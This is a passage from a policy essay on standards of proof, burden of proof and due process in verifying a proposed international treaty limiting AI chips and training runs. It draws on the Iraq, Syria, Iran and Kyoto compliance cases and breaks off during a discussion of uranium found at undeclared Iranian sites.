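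Hans Blix's inspectors at UNMOVIC compared what Iraq had made or imported with what it could show it had used or destroyed. One of the largest gaps came from an Iraqi air force document. Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document recorded only 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that this quantity was unaccounted for. In February he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out.

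The figure of 1,000 tonnes was the difference between two records, either of which could have been wrong. The document might have left out some units, or Iraq might have exaggerated how many bombs it had used to conceal others. Nobody had seen a stockpile of that size, but a round figure for a quantity of poison sounds like a count of one. In his address to Congress in January 2003, George W. Bush listed enough material for 25,000 litres of anthrax, among other things, and said that Saddam Hussein had neither accounted for it nor given any evidence of having destroyed it.

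In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed large stocks of weapons without the required supervision, hoping to conceal how much it had possessed. In doing so it also destroyed evidence that would later have helped it. Because Iraq had hidden whole programmes before, it was plausible that it was still hiding weapons, and it seemed absurd that a government would destroy its most valuable weapons and keep no proof. In 2003 Iraq dug up bomb fragments and proposed testing the soil where it said it had poured away anthrax, but Blix doubted that even advanced tests would settle how much had been there.

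The distinction between "unaccounted for" and "hidden" weapons mattered less legally than it should have, because Iraq was failing to meet its obligations either way. A government could be right that Iraq was in breach and still mislead the public about whether the weapons existed. A treaty body can prevent this by reporting separately whether the state has accounted for its chips and how likely it is that the missing ones are running at a secret site.

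### When the inspected state should carry the burden

In international courts, whoever makes a claim must usually prove it. But in a 2010 case about a Guinean businessman whom Congo had detained and expelled, the ICJ held that Guinea did not always have to prove that officials had failed to follow a required procedure. If they had followed it, Congo should normally have had the documents to show it.

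A treaty can require chip owners to keep serial numbers, sales receipts and proof of disposal from the day it enters into force. If 2,000 chips later go missing, it is fair to ask the government to explain. It would be much less fair to demand the same records for chips that a company threw away years earlier, when nobody had to keep such records.

The question must also be one the state can answer. The government can open the telecoms building to inspectors, but it cannot show that no secret data centre exists anywhere in the country. In March 2003, UNMOVIC tried to make Iraq's task finite by grouping its open questions into 29 clusters and listing what Iraq could do to help resolve each one. The idea was good, but the list reached the Security Council less than two weeks before the war.

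Even a cooperative government may be unable to make a fully accurate declaration. Syria's new authorities facilitated 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Yet *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not believe a completely accurate declaration is possible. In January 2026, inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Few people would have assumed carelessness if the old government had lost them, but in this case the inspectors are waiting for the findings of an investigation opened by the Syrian army (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

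Under a reasonable compromise, a failure to explain missing chips could trigger more inspections or closer monitoring, but the accuser would still have to prove that someone used them in a prohibited training run.

### What a refusal proves

An adverse inference treats a state's refusal to answer or give access as evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often guilty states refuse than innocent ones. Suppose 80 percent of guilty governments and 40 percent of innocent ones would keep inspectors out of a telecoms building because it carries intelligence traffic. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. If a positive power test has already put the probability of a violation at 15 percent, the refusal raises it to about 26 percent.

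Now suppose the treaty offers a way to protect secrets during the visit, and only 5 percent of innocent governments still refuse. The likelihood ratio becomes 16 and the probability rises to about 74 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a treaty body should protect secrets if it wants to learn more from a refusal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does this through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. At the telecoms building, the host could switch off its screens and cover the telephone equipment while inspectors traced the power cables and looked for AI chips. A government that rejected these terms and proposed no alternative would need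 a good explanation.

Courts and investigators have been cautious about drawing inferences from a state's refusal to hand over evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the ICJ drew no conclusion from that. In the Bosnian case, Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. The Court neither ordered full copies nor openly held the gaps against Serbia, and its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised this in his dissent. His complaint has some force, because the victims of a well-documented crime had to prove their case without documents that the accused state possessed.

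The OPCW's team also drew no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate, even though the Security Council had ordered Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access". Nor did it treat threats against witnesses as evidence of who was responsible. Its finding on Ltamenah therefore doesn't depend on Syria's silence.

A refusal can itself also be a breach. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites that the IAEA suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste, and the agency's Board found it in non-compliance without having to prove what the sites held. An AI treaty could treat an unjustified refusal the same way, with a separate, modest penalty. That would punish obstruction without treating it as proof of a secret training run.

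### Should the standard fall when certainty is impossible?

John Carlson, who ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office for about two decades, thinks the law of verification needs to adapt to uncertainty. Inspectors traditionally checked whether a state's declaration was true. They now also search for undeclared activities, and finding no evidence rarely settles whether these exist. He expects judgments about such unknowns to become more common as arms control expands.

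He points out that international tribunals are not bound by a fixed standard of proof. They consider what is practical and, in suitable cases, accept a balance of probabilities. He would also give more weight to other states' interests and less to the inspected state's rights, to strengthen the duty to cooperate and be transparent. Otherwise, the better a government hides evidence, the safer it is from a finding of breach. This problem is worse with AI, which leaves fewer traces than uranium.

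When the evidence is too poor to prove a breach, a compliant state probably can't prove its innocence either, so lowering the standard of proof makes the accused bear the risk of the inspectors' ignorance. In 2003, Iraq had a strong duty to cooperate, and its accusers were content with much less than certainty. Iraq cooperated badly, but it did not have the weapons it was accused of having. Judgments based on a state's whole pattern of behaviour also leave more room for politics, since the same secretive habits look worse in a rival than in an ally.

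The Corfu Channel judgment suggests a better approach to serious findings. The ICJ gave Britain more freedom to rely on circumstantial evidence without lowering the standard of proof. An AI treaty body could likewise accept power records, missing serial numbers and purchases of cooling equipment as proof, without requiring direct evidence of the training run, but find a breach only if together they leave no reasonable alternative explanation. Carlson's stronger duty to cooperate is easier to defend than a lower standard of proof, provided that inspectors protect secrets and ask only for things the state can supply.

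### A sliding scale

His proposal is also more attractive if the standard falls only for mild measures. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, describes enforcement as a spectrum that runs from technical help to public shaming, suspended privileges and sanctions. A treaty could demand stronger proof for each harsher step, in line with the rule that the required probability depends on the cost of each error. For the telecoms building, the scale might look like this:

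| Step | Standard | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A specific doubt that the host has not resolved | One positive power test |
| Temporary chip shutdown | Reasonable grounds to believe | Two independent signals, or inspectors who find undeclared chips |
| Sanctions | Clear and convincing evidence | Undeclared chips, plus proof that the government knew about them |
| Force | Fully conclusive evidence | Proof of a dangerous prohibited project that nothing milder can stop |

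An inspection needs a lower standard than any of the usual four. After a single positive test, the building was only 15 percent likely to be illegal, and no prudent person would believe the accusation at that probability. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has suitable language, since it requires the OPCW's staff to tell its Executive Council about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over compliance. MIRI's draft could define "credible" information this way for inspections.

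The standard of proof for a shutdown is harder to set. Shutting down a declared data centre by mistake does little harm. But a government cannot switch off chips that it denies having, and cutting the power to a genuine telephone exchange could block emergency calls. At the telecoms building, inspectors would therefore have to find the chips first, unless the host refused to let them in. Two signals that put the probability at 77 percent might formally justify the order, but they wouldn't identify the equipment to switch off.

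The treaty must also settle who bears the burden of proof once sanctions are in place. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had to satisfy the Security Council before sanctions would be lifted, so any permanent member could keep them in place with its veto. If sanctions instead expired after six months, the accusers would have to persuade the deciding body again to renew them. Broad sanctions hurt ordinary people, and mistaken sanctions that continue by default can do more harm than the original decision to impose them.

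The ICJ has applied a demanding standard of proof to the use of force. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another, and it claimed self-defence. In 2003 the Court put the burden on the United States to prove that Iran was responsible. It described the evidence about the mine as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that the attacks were not justified. A state that bombed the telecoms building on the basis of two independent signals would fail that test.

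If the standard of proof rises with the consequences for the accused, the treaty body can respond to a grave suspicion at once with an inspection, because a milder step requires less proof. If the standard rose with the gravity of the charge, as it did in the Bosnian case, it would protect the worst violators best. People who expect a secret project to cause human extinction will make that objection to the scale described here too, and it remains strong where the suspect blocks every milder step and the project is days from completion. Deciding what to do in that situation would be hard under any standard of proof.

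Findings also tend to be stated with more certainty as people repeat them. The OPCW's team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in Ltamenah, but the Arms Control Association's headline used the word "confirms". A government could obtain a finding that met the standard of proof for a shutdown, then cite it to justify a missile strike. The treaty body should state the standard of proof next to every finding and reassess the evidence before each harsher step.

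The OPCW's members followed something like a sliding scale with Syria. After the team's first report, the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the conference of member states suspended several of its rights. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the Executive Council restored those rights in July 2026, after the new government declared the weapons that inspectors found.

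The United States launched airstrikes within days of the chemical attacks on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018, before international investigators had determined who was responsible. The joint OPCW-UN body took more than six months to blame Syria for the first attack. The OPCW's own team took almost five years to do so for the second, and its finding met only the "reasonable grounds" standard.

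## The accused state's right to see the evidence and respond

Syria had years to answer the OPCW's investigators and refused to cooperate with them. A government that does want to answer, for example about chips in a telecoms building on its territory, would first need notice of a specific charge. It can check whether one building has held more than 16 H100-equivalents since March, but it can't check a charge of "pursuing dangerous AI". It would need time to investigate, because if the chips belong to a tenant, the government may not know about them. It would also need access to the evidence, or to enough of it to notice a mistake, and a hearing where its experts could speak to the decision-makers and take their questions. The decision-makers should then issue a reasoned decision that addresses the government's answer, so that other states can tell whether anyone considered it.

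Guilty governments will also use the right to see the evidence and respond. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, recall that while North Korea kept inspectors out, it offered mostly invalid excuses and claimed to be in full compliance. They see this habit of self-justification as a reason for an impartial forum, rather than unfriendly governments, to judge the excuses. The deciding body also needs the accused state's response because it may contain evidence that no one else can supply. Iraq's old committee minutes, which nobody outside Iraq could have supplied, explained why its aluminium tubes had such tight tolerances.

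### What existing treaties promise

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, covers the right to respond in half a sentence. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. In doing so, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide any necessary reassurance.

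The paragraph sets no deadline, doesn't mention documents or a hearing, and doesn't require the Board to give reasons. A Board in a hurry could decide that one meeting was a reasonable opportunity, while a state with something to hide could keep asking for more meetings. The word "reassurance" also puts most of the burden of proof on the state, since the agency only has to be unable to verify compliance.

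Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer and must explain how its information resolves the doubt. If the request goes through the Executive Council, the Council must pass it on within 24 hours. If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts look into the matter. If the doubt isn't resolved within 60 days, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all the members.

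The article does not require the doubting state to show its evidence, and it does not ensure an informative reply. In October 2021, 45 states used the procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the ten days, largely with questions for several of the states that had accused it. The Convention also allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice for a proper hearing, but only if both sides agree. Dunworth notes that no member has ever taken this route.

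Deadlines in other treaties vary widely. The landmine treaty allows 28 days for a clarification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, allows 48 hours, presumably because radioactive gases can reveal a test, and some of them decay within days. Drafters have therefore already accepted less than the five days in MIRI's draft when evidence was likely to disappear. But a state accused of a nuclear test has to explain one event at one place, which is usually easier than accounting for several thousand chips.

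### Greece before the Kyoto enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, provides the fullest version of the right. It capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions and let them trade emission allowances. Its ten-member enforcement branch could suspend a country from trading for breaking the rules.

One rule required each country to run a reliable system for estimating its emissions. Expert reviewers doubted that Greece still had one after responsibility for it passed from one institution to another. Their report reached the compliance committee on 31 December 2007, and on 22 January 2008 the branch decided that there was a case to answer. Greece sent a written submission, and its officials appeared at a hearing in early March. On 6 March the branch issued a preliminary finding, with reasons, that Greece was not in compliance.

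Greece then had four weeks to respond to the preliminary finding, and did so. On 17 April the branch confirmed the finding, explained that Greece's response did not give sufficient grounds to change it, and suspended the country from emissions trading. This final decision came 108 days after the reviewers' report. Greece repaired its system, and the branch restored its trading rights on 13 November.

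The preliminary finding is the step most worth copying. It gives the accused state a draft of the decision, so the state can point to exactly where the reasoning went wrong before anyone has announced a breach and would be embarrassed to withdraw it. If the state could respond only to the original accusation, it would have to guess which parts the judges believed.

A country could also appeal to the conference of all the parties, but only over its emissions target and only if it believed the branch had denied it due process. The conference could overturn a decision only by a three-quarters majority. Croatia appealed in January 2010 and withdrew its appeal in August 2011, before the conference had ruled. The conference is a large political meeting held once a year, so an appeal to it is of little use to a state that needs an answer within a month.

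The enforcement branch also had no spies to protect, because the evidence against Greece came from Greece's own records and from reviewers who published their report. A few weeks' delay did practically no harm to the climate. In a case about a secret AI project, there would be spies to protect, and a delay of that length would be more harmful.

### The documents Iran could not copy

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents about secret weapons work in Iran. The documents, which diplomats came to call the "alleged studies", came from the United States and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved*, had purportedly been smuggled out of Iran on a laptop. The IAEA (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They concerned producing a uranium compound called green salt, testing high explosives,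 and redesigning the Shahab 3 missile's warhead section to carry a new payload.

ElBaradei told the Financial Times that the agency had to show Iran the papers, adding, "I can not charge them without sharing with them the charges." Under a plan agreed with Iran in August 2007, the IAEA shared some of the material between February and May 2008. The agency held much of it only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. In September 2008 an Iranian official complained of an accusation made "without presentation of any document". This was an exaggeration, since Iran had seen some of the documents, but Iran had nothing it could have tested in a laboratory.

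Iran answered in May 2008 with 117 pages. It confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations, but pointed out faults in the documents' form and format and called them forged. The IAEA noted that the reply concentrated on these faults. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because inspectors had used the same kind of faults to expose the Niger forgeries. A government that never did the work can also say little about its substance except that it didn't happen. But Iran could have let inspectors meet the people and visit the workshops named in the documents. International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged* describes the deadlock in 2009. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to ElBaradei that Washington had handed over no originals because it had none, while the IAEA reported that Iran was refusing to provide documents, access to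 sites or interviews with nuclear officials.

A 2003 letter shows how hard it was to settle disputes by letting Iran respond to the evidence. The IAEA's copy had handwritten notes that supposedly tied it to the missile project. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), Iran showed inspectors the original in January 2008, and it had no notes. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, took this as a sign of forgery. The IAEA accepted that the original was genuine, but concluded that it showed a direct link between the documents and Iran.

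Both sides read too much into the letter. It shows that whoever assembled the collection had at least one real Iranian document. An Iranian official might have written the notes on a copy, leaving the original unmarked, or a forger might have added them later, and the letter would look the same. Comparing the handwriting could have helped, but Common Dreams (2008) cites an American source who said that Washington refused to give Iran a copy because Iranian security staff could then identify the writer. Sharing it could have put someone's life at risk if the notes were genuine, but the refusal would also have protected a forger.

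Critics also pointed to the drawings of the warhead, which are dated March and April 2003 but show an older shape. Truthout's *Evidence of Iran Nuclear Weapons Program May Be Fraudulent* quotes the missile expert Mike Elleman, who thought Iran must have begun work on a new shape by 2002. Olli Heinonen, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, suggested the engineers might have received their orders before the missile programme switched models and been unable to change their plans. His explanation is plausible, since Iraq's rocket engineers had done stranger things, but similar reasoning could excuse almost any mistake by a forger.

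The journalist Gareth Porter counted eight major indications that the documents were fabricated. He also wrote the articles in Common Dreams and Truthout, so these should count as one critic's case, not three. His 2009 article for Inter Press Service, *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran*, reports a deep division inside the agency between Heinonen's supporters and sceptics. A diplomatic source told him that ElBaradei had never endorsed the documents because they did not meet his standards of evidence.

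### How the IAEA checked them

ElBaradei left office in 2009, and two years later the agency under Yukiya Amano judged its information to be "overall, credible". Its staff had met several times with the state that supplied the documents, asked what forensic tests it had done, and sought more detail about the underlying sources. More than ten states had provided further material, including financial records, travel records and information about purchases. The IAEA had also bought satellite images, searched published papers, and interviewed people involved, including a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran with centrifuge technology. The agency found that the information from these sources was consistent in its technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates.

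Agreement among ten states is persuasive only if they didn't rely on the same source. France and the United States had shared a source over Niger. The IAEA called its sources independent but did not publish enough for an outsider to check. It is easier to trust the independence of the evidence from the agency's own interviews and images, and from Iran's admissions.

Some of the new information was also open to dispute. The agency said that Iran had installed a large cylinder for explosives tests at the Parchin military site in 2000. Robert Kelley, who had led IAEA teams in Iraq, found this implausible and pointed out that the foreign expert whose design the cylinder supposedly followed had said he was still working on the design that year, according to Inter Press Service's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014).

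### The assessment of 2015

In July 2015, as part of the wider diplomacy over its nuclear programme, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a timetable to settle these questions. Iran had a month to give written explanations, and did so on 15 August. The agency had a month to reply, and sent its questions on 8 September. For each subject, the agency listed the signs that had worried it, reviewed what it had learned since 2011, and said what it wanted to know. The two sides met on seven days in September and October, and inspectors visited several sites. They held a final technical meeting on 24 November.

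The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme*, published on 2 December 2015, concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of activities relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and some activities after that. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency had no credible sign that the work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

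The answers and further checks had changed parts of the agency's assessment. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at one laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms Iran declared. The agency re-examined this and decided that measurement uncertainty could account for the difference. It now considered one sign of work on a neutron source, the part that starts the chain reaction, weaker than before. It also acknowledged that civilian use of Iran's type of fast detonator was growing. And it corrected the location of an explosives experiment from "the region of" Marivan to a place called Marivan, so an innocent government that tried to check the earlier charge would have been looking in the wrong area.

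Other answers did not match the evidence. Iran said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents and listed five such accidents, but the agency found that they did not fit the timing of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator either. Inspectors could check these explanations only because Iran had finally provided them.

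The assessment gives less evidence on whether the documents were genuine. Inspectors visited two workshops described in the documents and confirmed that the descriptions were accurate. This is some evidence that the documents were genuine, but a well-informed forger would also have used real workshops, just as Curveball described real buildings. The agency had received no information about the warhead's firing system beyond the documents themselves, and it drew no separate conclusion about it. It also judged the green salt process to be flawed and far below what Iran could already do in its declared programme, which could mean that the engineers were incompetent or that the documents were badly forged.

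The IAEA does not directly address the claim of forgery, although this had been Iran's main answer for seven years. It could have said which documents it relied on, which of Iran's objections it had tested, and whether its conclusion would stand without the disputed papers. The conclusion may well stand without them, given how much of the evidence came from other sources.

The IAEA Board closed the matter with a resolution on 15 December 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. Iran's written comments on the assessment are dated 7 January. The IAEA circulated them to all members the next day, 24 days after the Board's decision, in *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). Under the Kyoto procedure, Iran would have been able to comment on a draft.

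### Ways to handle secret evidence

Suppose an agent inside the telecoms building has reported racks of AI chips there. The accusing government won't hand over the report, because it might expose the agent.

The accuser could give the host government a summary of its agent's report. If the accuser writes that somebody saw chips on the second floor in May, the host can reply that builders had closed the second floor that month. But if only eight people entered the building in May, the host's security service now has eight suspects. To protect the agent better, the accuser would have to make the charge vaguer, for example by writing only that somebody saw chips there during the first half of the year. There might then be sixty suspects, but the host would have much less to rebut.

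The EU's highest court faced a similar problem in 2013 in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the UN linked him to al-Qaeda. The court accepted that security could justify giving him a summary instead of the evidence, but said judges must then consider how much the secrecy reduced the evidence's value. A treaty body could do the same, giving less weight to an agent's report when the accused state can respond to less of it.

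Letting the accused state see the evidence but not keep copies, which is roughly what Iran got, mainly prevents it from publishing the evidence or testing it at leisure. This gives the source only limited protection, because an official who sees a page can remember a turn of phrase or recognise the handwriting. Viewing is more useful if the accused can bring its own experts, take notes, and compare the suspect documents with genuine ones. It is close to worthless for a power recording, because an expert can't tell from a graph on a screen whether the analysis was right and needs the data to repeat it.

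A cleared panel would consist of a few experts, acceptable to both sides, who see all the evidence and report their conclusions. For the annotated letter, Iran could have supplied handwriting samples from several hundred employees, and the panel could have reported whether any matched without revealing whose. An Iranian commentary, *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, says that Iran had asked since 2007 for an independent team to examine the evidence and that the United States always refused, though this is one side's account. If a treaty set up such a panel in advance, it would be clear which side was unwilling to use it.

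Panels share a weakness with the "special advocates" used in some British security cases. A special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the suspect, but can hardly discuss the case with the suspect after seeing it, and so may not know, for example, that the suspect was abroad on the day in question. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that suspects must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. An AI treaty panel would likewise need to be able to question the accused state, and each question would reveal a little of the evidence. There may also be few potential members whom an intelligence agency would trust with its sources and a rival government would trust with its reputation.

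The accuser could also, as Ifft suggests, tell inspectors where to look without handing over the report. In 2018 Israel identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran could not credibly explain. The agency could then rely on its own samples instead of having to decide whether to trust Israel's sources.

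This protects both the agent and the accused, whose officials can watch the inspectors at work and dispute what they find. It should be the normal method for the telecoms building, where inspectors can check whether the chips are there. But it works only while there is something left to inspect. Israel bombed a site in Syria in September 2007, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) records that the agency did not receive the information alleging that it had been a nuclear reactor until May 2008. By then inspectors could no longer visit the building, nor could Syria use it to disprove the charge. A training run that ended last winter, on chips that have since moved, poses the same problem.

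In such cases, a treaty body would have to fall back on the panel and a summary for the accused. It should not base a finding mainly on evidence that the accused has had no chance to answer, even in outline. Some guilty states will escape a finding under this rule. Their accusers could still disclose more, and they are the ones who can judge whether the finding is worth the risk to a source.

### Is five days enough?

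Whether the five days in MIRI's draft are fair depends on the question the state must answer. Five days is generous if the question is whether the telecoms building contains AI chips, because the government could open the building to inspection on the first day.

Suppose the accused state finds that 5,000 chips belong to a tenant and must identify them. AI servers usually hold eight chips, so there would be about 625 servers. At five minutes per server, recording the serial numbers would take 52 hours of work, or about a day for a team of seven. Collecting the lease and purchase invoices might take another day or two if the tenant cooperates. A competent government could meet the deadline, though with little time to spare if the request arrived just before a national holiday or if the government had no AI specialists of its own.

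Five days is not enough to show what the chips did over the previous three months. The tenant would have to produce logs, experts would have to check them against power records, and inspectors would want to rerun some of the work. Five days is also too short to trace 30,000 chips missing from a national register, some of which may have gone to a foreign buyer who is slow to cooperate. In 2015, Iran and the IAEA needed 141 days to get from an agreed timetable to the assessment, after a decade of argument about the same subjects.

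A longer deadline would not let more training happen if inspectors were already watching the chips, and even five days is too long to stop a one-day run. The treaty could therefore split the reply in two. Within 48 hours, the accused state would have to say whether the site exists, who controls it and whether inspectors can enter. It would then have perhaps four weeks to answer the full charge, and another week or two to comment on a draft finding. The exact figures matter less than having separate deadlines for the urgent reply and the full defence.

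### When answering becomes stalling

The IAEA first asked to visit the suspected building at Parchin in February 2012 but did not get in until 20 September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed that Iran had shrouded the building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures nearby, and scraped the ground over a wide area. Between January 2012 and May 2013, the IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks about how to proceed, with no concrete result.

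When inspectors arrived, the cylinder was not in the building. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA found no trace of them in its samples. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there, and it still could not say what had happened in the building.

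From the moment it receives notice, the accused state should have to preserve the evidence by leaving the site as it is, and let inspectors or cameras confirm this from outside. Breaking this duty would be a separate violation, like an unjustified refusal to admit inspectors. The duty would also protect an innocent government, because nobody could later interpret a routine renovation as a clean-up. At the telecoms building, the state would have to preserve logs and stored models as well as the physical site. Cameras can't detect the deletion of files, so inspectors would need to seal copies of the data early, even if they could not read them until later.

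If a country did not respond to a preliminary finding under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance procedure, the enforcement branch confirmed the finding and the case ended. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, as long as the draft finding already met the standard of proof on the available evidence. A state that wanted more time would have to name the record it was waiting for and say who had it. It could reasonably get one extension if a supplier was slow to answer, but not a third for the same invoice.

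Accusers can stall too. The IAEA knew of the alleged studies in 2005 but did not share documents with Iran under the agreed plan until 2008. It complained that some members' restrictions on what it could show Iran were making detailed discussions harder. It kept receiving new material after Iran had replied, and wrote to Iran about it in October 2010. Each addition gave Iran a fair reason, or at least a good excuse, to ask for more time. The treaty should therefore begin the response period when the accused receives the evidence, not when the accuser announces the charge, and restart it only for the parts of the charge that new evidence changes. An accuser that wanted a quick finding would then have to hand over its evidence quickly.

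## Iran: when to declare a breach

Deadlines for the accused state achieve little if the body judging it can wait indefinitely. By November 2003 the IAEA's Board knew that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for years, but it didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It made a second finding of non-compliance in June 2025, one day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The Board then took almost 15 months to report that finding to the UN Security Council.

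### The steps in Article XII.C

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out the procedure for finding a state in non-compliance. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith", and must report it to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state doesn't remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board can also cut off the agency's assistance or suspend the state's privileges as a member.

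Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance, call on it to remedy the breach and report it to the UN all at once or one step at a time. Most of the argument about Iran has been about the time between these steps.

The IAEA's process for reporting non-compliance is in theory "clear, straightforward, and automatic", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. The governing article of the agency's statute uses "shall" at each step, and New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that this makes the report to the Security Council mandatory. But the article sets no deadlines and doesn't define non-compliance, so a Board that doesn't want to report a state to the Council can avoid using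 the word. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to then.

### Twenty-two months of diplomacy

ElBaradei reported on 10 November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material, what it had done with the material, and where it had processed and stored it. Later that month the Board deplored Iran's breaches of its obligation to comply. It did not say that Iran was in non-compliance, and this wording is hard to explain except as a way to avoid reporting Iran to the Security Council.

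The Board had serious reasons to wait. In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. In December Iran signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and ask for more information, and began to apply it voluntarily. A referral to the Council might have ended both the suspension and this cooperation. The Iraq war was only months old, and several governments feared that a referral would lead to war with Iran too.

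The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, at Isfahan. The Board urged it to restore the suspension "on a voluntary basis", as Langenbach records, and Iran refused. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

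The finding in the IAEA's 2005 resolution refers to failures that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003. Inspectors had learned more since then, but the core of the case was 22 months old. The main change was that Iran had resumed an activity it had suspended voluntarily, which did not itself breach its safeguards agreement. Iran could therefore say, with some justification, that the Board had punished it for leaving the negotiations.

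Supporters of the delay were also right that a finding would reduce inspectors' access. After the September vote, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned that Iran would end its voluntary concessions, including the Additional Protocol, if the Board insisted on the resolution. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, and inspectors lost the extra access it had given them.

### Goldschmidt's case against waiting

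Goldschmidt thinks the Board should have made its finding in 2003, when it already had the facts. The Statute required it to act on them, and the delay showed other governments that a state could avoid a finding by negotiating. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had finished the conversion plant at Isfahan in the calm the talks provided.

Goldschmidt also disputes that reporting a state to the Security Council must be a punishment. In March 2004 the Board found Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons programme, in non-compliance. It informed the Council and praised Libya's cooperation in the same resolution. Later that year South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Goldschmidt objects to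 such differences in treatment, and a less popular state accused of a breach would object too.

As a remedy, he proposes that the Security Council adopt general resolutions in advance. If the Board found any state in non-compliance, inspectors would automatically gain wider powers there, while states in good standing would be unaffected. Because governments would agree to these rules before knowing whom they would affect, an accused state would find it harder to call the rules political.

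Goldschmidt is persuasive about the finding itself. By the end of 2003 Iran had admitted many of the facts, and further diplomacy could not change what it had done in the 1990s. But his remedy gives a Board that wants to protect a friendly state one more reason not to make a finding, because the finding would automatically trigger unwelcome consequences for that state.

An AI treaty could require the deciding body to vote within a month of its inspectors' final report, but let it postpone the response. If it postponed, it would have to say publicly what the breach was, why it was waiting, and when it would review the case. Negotiators could then still offer the state something for cooperating, without pretending that the breach was an open question. A 22-month wait would make little sense, since the 30-megawatt building could complete more than 600 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

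### Uranium where Iran had declared none

The second case began with the warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district that Israel had identified in 2018. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples there and at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and a place the agency calls Marivan. They found man-made uranium particles at all three. A fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, was no longer worth sampling because Iran had demolished it and cleared the ground in 2003 and 2004.

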